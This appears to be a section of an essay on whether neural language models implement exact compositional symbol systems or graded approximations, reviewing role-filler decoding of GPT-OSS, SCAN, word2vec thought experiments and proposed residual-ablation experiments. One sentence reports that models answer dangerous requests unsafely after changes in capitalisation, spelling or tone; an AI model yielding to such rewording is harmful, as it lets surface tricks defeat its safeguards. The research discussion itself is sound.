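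A toy example shows how this could produce the same result. Take four sentences that contain *polite*, and suppose that the decoder measures how strongly each vector points in the direction for that word. It reports the word only if the reading is above 0.5, because sentences without *polite* sometimes give readings almost that high. The equation uses one strength for *polite* in every sentence, and the best fit is the average:

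| What happens in the model | Real readings | Words recovered | Fitted reading | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strength of the word varies | 1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| One vector omits the word | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 4 of 4 |
| The word is exact, but another feature overlaps with it | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

Only the top row clearly describes an approximate symbol. In the middle row, the model stores *polite* exactly or not at all, and the equation restores it where it is missing. Such an omission isn't necessarily a fault, because later tokens can still attend to *polite* itself, so the full stop doesn't need to keep a complete copy.

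In the bottom row, GPT-OSS always stores *polite* with a strength of 1, and some other feature adds 0.2 or subtracts 0.6. That feature might help the model predict the next sentence, though it would interfere with a decoder that only has to repeat the sentence before it.

A better decoder would help distinguish these cases. McCoy and colleagues' decoder first compressed GPT-OSS's 2,880 numbers to 1,024, and it may not have learned to correct for everything else in the vector. A decoder that also read the other feature could add back the missing 0.6 in the bottom row, but no decoder could recover the word from the vector in the middle row. If a larger decoder with more training raised the score from 71 per cent to nearly 96, the code would look much more exact.

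The experiment supports limitivism less strongly than McCoy and colleagues suggest. It shows that role-filler structure is easier to read by itself than in a real vector, but this could also be true of an exact symbol system that shared its vector with other information.

Limitivism needs to be more specific, because McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant. Their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size, unlimited numerical precision and the disappearance of noise. If the limit is the disappearance of noise, limitivism is hard to distinguish from the view that networks are exact systems with noise. The other versions make different predictions. For example, if more training brings networks closer to symbol systems, the gap between the real and fitted vectors should shrink as a model trains.

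### A compositional code need not extend to new cases

Experiments from before the current generation of language models found that networks often failed to handle a familiar word in a new role. A network that stores sentences by putting fillers into roles might be expected to succeed. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, the set of commands that Soulos and colleagues later studied. In one test, the training examples gave the meaning of "jump" but left out longer commands containing it, which the network then had to carry out. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning, and found the errors with *hedgehog* as an object.

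These failures seem to conflict with the evidence that the codes are compositional. McCoy and colleagues explain how both could be true with a thought experiment about word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. Suppose that it learns these vectors (the numbers are invented):

- man: (0, 1)
- woman: (0, −1)
- king: (2, 1)
- queen: (2, −1)

In this example, king − man + woman is (2, −1), which is exactly *queen*. The first number represents royalty and the second represents gender, so the code is compositional.

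But word2vec doesn't calculate the vector for *queen* from royalty and gender. It has a look-up table with a separate entry for every word, and training adjusts each entry according to the company the word keeps. If the training text never contained *queen*, its entry would stay at its random starting values, say (0.3, 0.4), and the sum would no longer work. The pattern among the entries comes from training, and nothing in the program extends it to a word that training missed. (Later researchers questioned how well such sums work in practice, but the thought experiment only requires that they could.)

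*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans devised for the same distinction in people. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences, one speaker might know what each name and each predicate means, while another has learned a hundred separate sentence meanings. To tell them apart, Evans would introduce a new name in one sentence and see whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. The second speaker would fail, even if the hundred learned meanings were so regular that an equation with names and predicates fit them perfectly.

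McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this explanation applies to networks more complex than a table. A transformer takes its initial vector for *hedgehog* from a table, but it then processes that vector with weights it also uses for other words, which gives it a way to generalise that word2vec lacks. If *hedgehog* appeared only as a subject in training, though, training would not have pushed its vector to include whatever the later layers need for objects.

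An experiment could locate the failure. Researchers would train a network on sentences that never have *hedgehog* as the object and fit the role-filler equation to the network's vectors for those sentences. They would then use the equation to calculate the vector for a sentence with *hedgehog* as the object, and substitute it for the network's own. If the network then gave the right answer, the problem was in building the representation. If it still failed, the problem was probably in how later layers use the representation.

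Such failures are hard to explain if every departure is attributed to noise. There is no obvious reason for interference to affect *hedgehog* as an object more than *squirrel* as an object, unless the network has learned the two words differently. The failure depends on which pairings occurred in training, and a rule for objects in general would apply regardless of them. A revisionist could propose a narrower rule that covers only the nouns the network has seen often enough in both roles, but would then need to predict which nouns those are.

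### What larger models changed

Networks can do much better on SCAN. According to Russin and colleagues, a design that kept the structure of a command separate from the meanings of its words scored 78.4 per cent on the test with "jump". A similar design, with added noise and other small changes, reached 98.8 per cent. In both, the network had to learn separately where to attend and how to translate each verb. "Jump twice" was therefore not entirely new to the network, which had practised "twice" with other verbs and "jump" on its own.

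A large language model can try the task from a few examples in its prompt. A version of GPT-3 got only 16.7 per cent right with an ordinary prompt, but 99.7 per cent with a prompt that led it through the problem in stages. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it must have had at least some of the operations it needed even when it scored low. In a slightly different test, GPT-4 scored 58 per cent. These models are now several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

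Russin and colleagues note that some researchers take such sensitivity to prompts as a sign that the ability is fragile and not real competence. An implementationalist could answer that the model has a general procedure but too few layers to complete it in one pass. It would support that answer if errors increased with the number of steps, regardless of the command's verb.

In 2023, meta-learning brought a small transformer close to perfect accuracy on SCAN. This method, which trains a network on many small problems, also made networks more systematic in other tests. Each training problem required a new combination, so the network had practice with problems of that sort. The procedure it learned worked beyond its training examples within this familiar family of tasks, but the network still failed on completely new kinds of problem.

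In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues judged the gap in compositionality between networks and people to be smaller than ever. They mention a language model that proved in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to occur in its training text. But they also cite models that respond unsafely to dangerous requests after changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone, which shouldn't affect the response. Models that work with images still have trouble binding properties to objects and producing rare combinations.

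In 2026, McCoy and colleagues still described neural networks as poor at generalising to new combinations. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because the *hedgehog* and "jump" results came from networks trained from scratch on one narrow task. A language model's training is so broad that researchers can rarely be sure a combination is new to it. Success with an unusual poem is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than success with *hedgehog* would have been, because Kim and Linzen controlled their network's training data.

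The training objective can also change which rule a network learns from the same data. Futrell and Mahowald describe experiments on turning statements into questions. From "The poet who can sing will leave", an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to get "Will the poet who can sing leave?" A rule that moved the first auxiliary would produce "Can the poet who sing will leave?" Recurrent networks in 2018 learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

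The recurrent networks, then, followed a different rule, which predicts their wrong questions as well as their right ones, so their errors were not noise. Futrell and Mahowald say that current language models represent hierarchical structure, but that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's are thought to.

### Content, frequency and human reasoning

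In logic, whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the argument. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, as replacing *roses* with *cats* shows. But the argument is tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues report that world knowledge interferes with judgements of validity in both people and language models. They add that the statistics of a model's training data can interfere with systematic reasoning, which suggests that common answers have an advantage over rare ones.

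These effects fit the graded explanation best, because the errors tend towards what is plausible or frequent, but they don't rule out exact rules. A model could have one mechanism that applies a rule of logic and another that estimates how believable the conclusion is, with both adding their results to the residual stream. The answer would then depend on content even if the first mechanism ignored it. To test this, researchers would have to find the state that represents validity and check whether it changes when only the believability of the conclusion does.

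McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS syllogisms about gamblers, painters and agents. The model has few relevant beliefs about such people, so the results reveal little about how believability affects its reasoning. But it still got 24 per cent of the syllogisms wrong, which means believability can't account for all its mistakes in logic.

The comparison with people makes networks' errors harder to interpret as evidence against symbols. People struggle with sentences that have several clauses nested inside one another, and many linguists attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule. Griffiths and colleagues think a similar explanation may apply to some of networks' failures on long inputs. If this explanation is acceptable for people, it should be acceptable for networks too, provided that their errors occur where the proposed limit would cause them.

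People may also generalise less widely than the usual standard assumes. Russin and colleagues raise the possibility that human compositionality, like that of the meta-trained network, works only in domains that evolution or experience has prepared people for. If so, failure on a completely new kind of problem doesn't distinguish networks from people. A shared failure also doesn't show that the two share a mechanism, since different systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

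### Removing what the equation misses

Researchers can test the competing explanations directly by separating a vector into the part that the equation explains and the part that it doesn't:

h = ĥ + r

Here ĥ is the fitted vector and r is the remainder. They can then keep only a proportion α of the remainder:

h_new = ĥ + αr

Setting α to 0 removes the remainder completely. McCoy and colleagues in effect did this when they gave GPT-OSS fitted vectors for six tasks, and the missing remainder made little difference. But a short program could solve nearly all of these tasks, so graded computation should matter least on them. McCoy and colleagues say the next step should include domains that are only partly systematic, such as ordinary language.

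Word combinations would be a good place to start. English speakers say "strong tea" and "powerful engine", but "powerful tea" sounds odd. With one role for the adjective and another for the noun, the equation adds a separate contribution for each word, so it implies that

ĥ(powerful tea) = ĥ(strong tea) − ĥ(strong engine) + ĥ(powerful engine)

This sum does not record which pairs are familiar. If GPT-OSS stores that information when it reads a pair, it must be in the remainder. Setting α to 0 should then weaken the model's preference for "strong tea" without affecting its grammar. If the preference did not weaken, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might recompute the pair's familiarity while writing its answer.

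Any large change to a vector could damage performance, so the experiment needs a control. Researchers could add the remainder from one sentence to the fitted vector of another:

h_new = ĥ_A + r_B

If the remainder is only noise, swapping it should make little difference on average. If it contains information about sentence B, the model's behaviour should shift in a direction predictable from B, for example towards treating an odd combination as natural.

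A loss of ability when α is 0 would count against the noise explanation, but a revisionist could still say that the equation lacked some symbols. Linguists treat "kicked the bucket" as a single unit, and "strong tea" might be another. Researchers could add such units to the equation and refit it. If a modest number of them restored the model's preferences, including in sentences not used for the fitting, the original list of symbols was incomplete. If every pair of words needed its own unit, with a strength that rose steadily with the pair's frequency, the expanded list would be a table of graded associations.
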